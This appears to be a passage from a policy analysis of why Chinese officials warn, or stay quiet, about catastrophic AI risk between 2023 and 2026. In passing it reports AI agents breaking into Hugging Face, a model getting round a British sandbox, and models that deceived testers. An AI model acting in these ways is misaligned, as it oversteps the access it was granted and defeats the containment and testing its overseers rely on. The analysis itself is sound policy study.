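The early warnings are the most useful part of the record because they came before several of the proposed causes. China's ambassador spoke of AI as a runaway horse in July 2023, and China signed the Bletchley text on "catastrophic" harm that November. In August 2024, Sheehan described a significant shift in how Chinese experts and officials saw AI safety, and dated its start to about two years earlier. TC260 included a loss-of-control scenario in its first framework that September, according to Channel NewsAsia. DeepSeek-R1, one of the proposed causes, did not appear until January 2025.

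So China's AI capability cannot explain why officials began to warn, though it does more to explain who warned. Before 2025 the warnings came from an ambassador, a science vice-minister and a standards committee, and afterwards from Xi. A leader whose country has no competitive models has little reason to spend time on AI's dangers, while a committee of specialists will list them anyway.

Events in 2026 also fit poorly with Lu's account. American companies released models well ahead of Kimi K3 in September, reopening the gap, yet *Qiushi* published its starkest sentence in November. If candour simply rose and fell with China's position, the journal's language should have been milder by then. The OpenAI incident in July probably mattered more to its editors than the model rankings.

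The evidence slightly favours the view that officials hold back more in front of foreign audiences than domestic ones. The bluntest warning was in Chinese, in a journal for Party officials. Xi's general remarks about risk were stronger before the Politburo in 2025 than before foreign guests a year later. At a Politburo session in January 2026, he also raised the idea of things getting out of control, six months before he did so in public. The New York Times reported the January remark as a warning about AI, while Rebecca Arcesati wrote in the DigiChina collection that he was discussing future technologies as a whole.

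But the difference is small, and there are counterexamples. Guo Jiakun told the foreign press in September that countries must keep AI from getting out of control. In August, the Foreign Ministry's AI coordinator, Sun Xiaobo, told an audience that included the UN's deputy secretary-general that "when security is not guaranteed, there will not be any development". He also said some models could reportedly attack critical infrastructure. Diplomats who thought the subject shameful would not have raised it with the UN.

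### Why the explanations are hard to separate

Within about five months in 2026, Chinese models approached the frontier, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, American researchers issued extinction warnings, Washington moved to close off access to rented chips, and Xi met Trump twice. Under most of the explanations, we would expect some change in official language after at least one of these events. But because the events came so close together, and the evidence covers one country in one year, nobody can isolate the cause.

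The explanations also overlap. "China trails" and "candour follows capability" are the same idea, applied before and after Chinese models catch up. Singer and Sheehan's account of China's policy swings rests on a similar measure, the leadership's confidence in its technology, so it can't independently support either. Officials who put political security first and officials who think AI is governable will both write rules about chatbots and say little about superintelligence. An official who believes regulation can handle AI will naturally suspect the motives of an American who says it can't, so his reply to Amodei would read just like one from an official who feared stigma.

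Official wording hides the differences further. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) found that China's statements at the UN in 2024 and 2025 relied on deliberate "normative ambiguity", meaning broad principles that people with different aims can accept. For example, a safety researcher, a censor and a supporter of domestically made chips can all approve of "always under human control", so its repetition is little help in working out which of them drafted it.

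Officials' reticence also has causes unrelated to AI. Kevin Xu, who runs an American technology hedge fund, told AFP that the two countries' safety problems are more alike than different, but that in China they "don't get litigated or go viral in public". Foreigners learn much about American worries from lawsuits, resignations and congressional hearings, and they have few such sources on China. Some of the apparent silence about catastrophic risk may therefore reflect the Chinese government's general reticence.

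### What survives of the claim

The strong version of the claim, that officials avoid naming catastrophic danger because doing so would stigmatise AI, is probably wrong. Xi has warned of loss of control, the journal *Qiushi* has warned of a threat to human survival, and state newspapers have reported American predictions of doom. If the government were that afraid of the subject, it would at least have kept the warning out of *Qiushi*.

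The foreign form of the argument holds up better as a narrower claim, that fear of others using "security" against China seems to shape what officials attach to a warning. Xi followed his call for human control with an attack on "overstretching" national security, *Qiushi* did much the same in July and November, and TC260 lists foreign export controls among the safety risks of AI. These clauses appear too regularly to be accidental. They make it harder for a foreign government to quote the warning as an argument for restrictions, and they may make senior figures comfortable issuing it. Fear of restriction would then explain the form of the warnings without reducing their number.

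Fear of stigmatising AI probably also influences which examples officials choose. The commentary on *Qiushi*'s website that called loss of control a real risk was about an American company's accident, and Chen Yixin named American models as threats to Chinese infrastructure. TC260's list of models that deceived testers gives no names. China's lag in AI would also explain some of this pattern, since the worst known incident of the summer was American. But the Chinese model Kimi K3 had already got round a British sandbox when Chen wrote, and he is not reported to have mentioned it.

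Within China, there is good evidence that fear of stigmatising AI limits what officials say about everyday harms, but not about extinction. Officials and state media try to calm people about jobs and products such as self-driving cars, where a frightened public could protest or refuse to buy. Extinction is too remote to provoke those reactions, which may be why editors can print warnings about it so freely. Even on jobs, the reassurance weakened when the NDRC promised in November to monitor AI's replacement of workers and give early warning of it.

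Of the rival explanations, Tse's fits the widest range of official texts, and political security best explains what the binding rules cover. Neither accounts for the suspicion of foreign motives that runs through the warnings, which the narrow version of the stigmatisation claim helps explain. Washington's conduct can also strengthen that suspicion. When Anthropic showed in 2026 that its Mythos model could find security flaws by itself, Beijing reacted with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it, according to Mint. Officials readily admitted that the model was dangerous and concluded that China needed one too.
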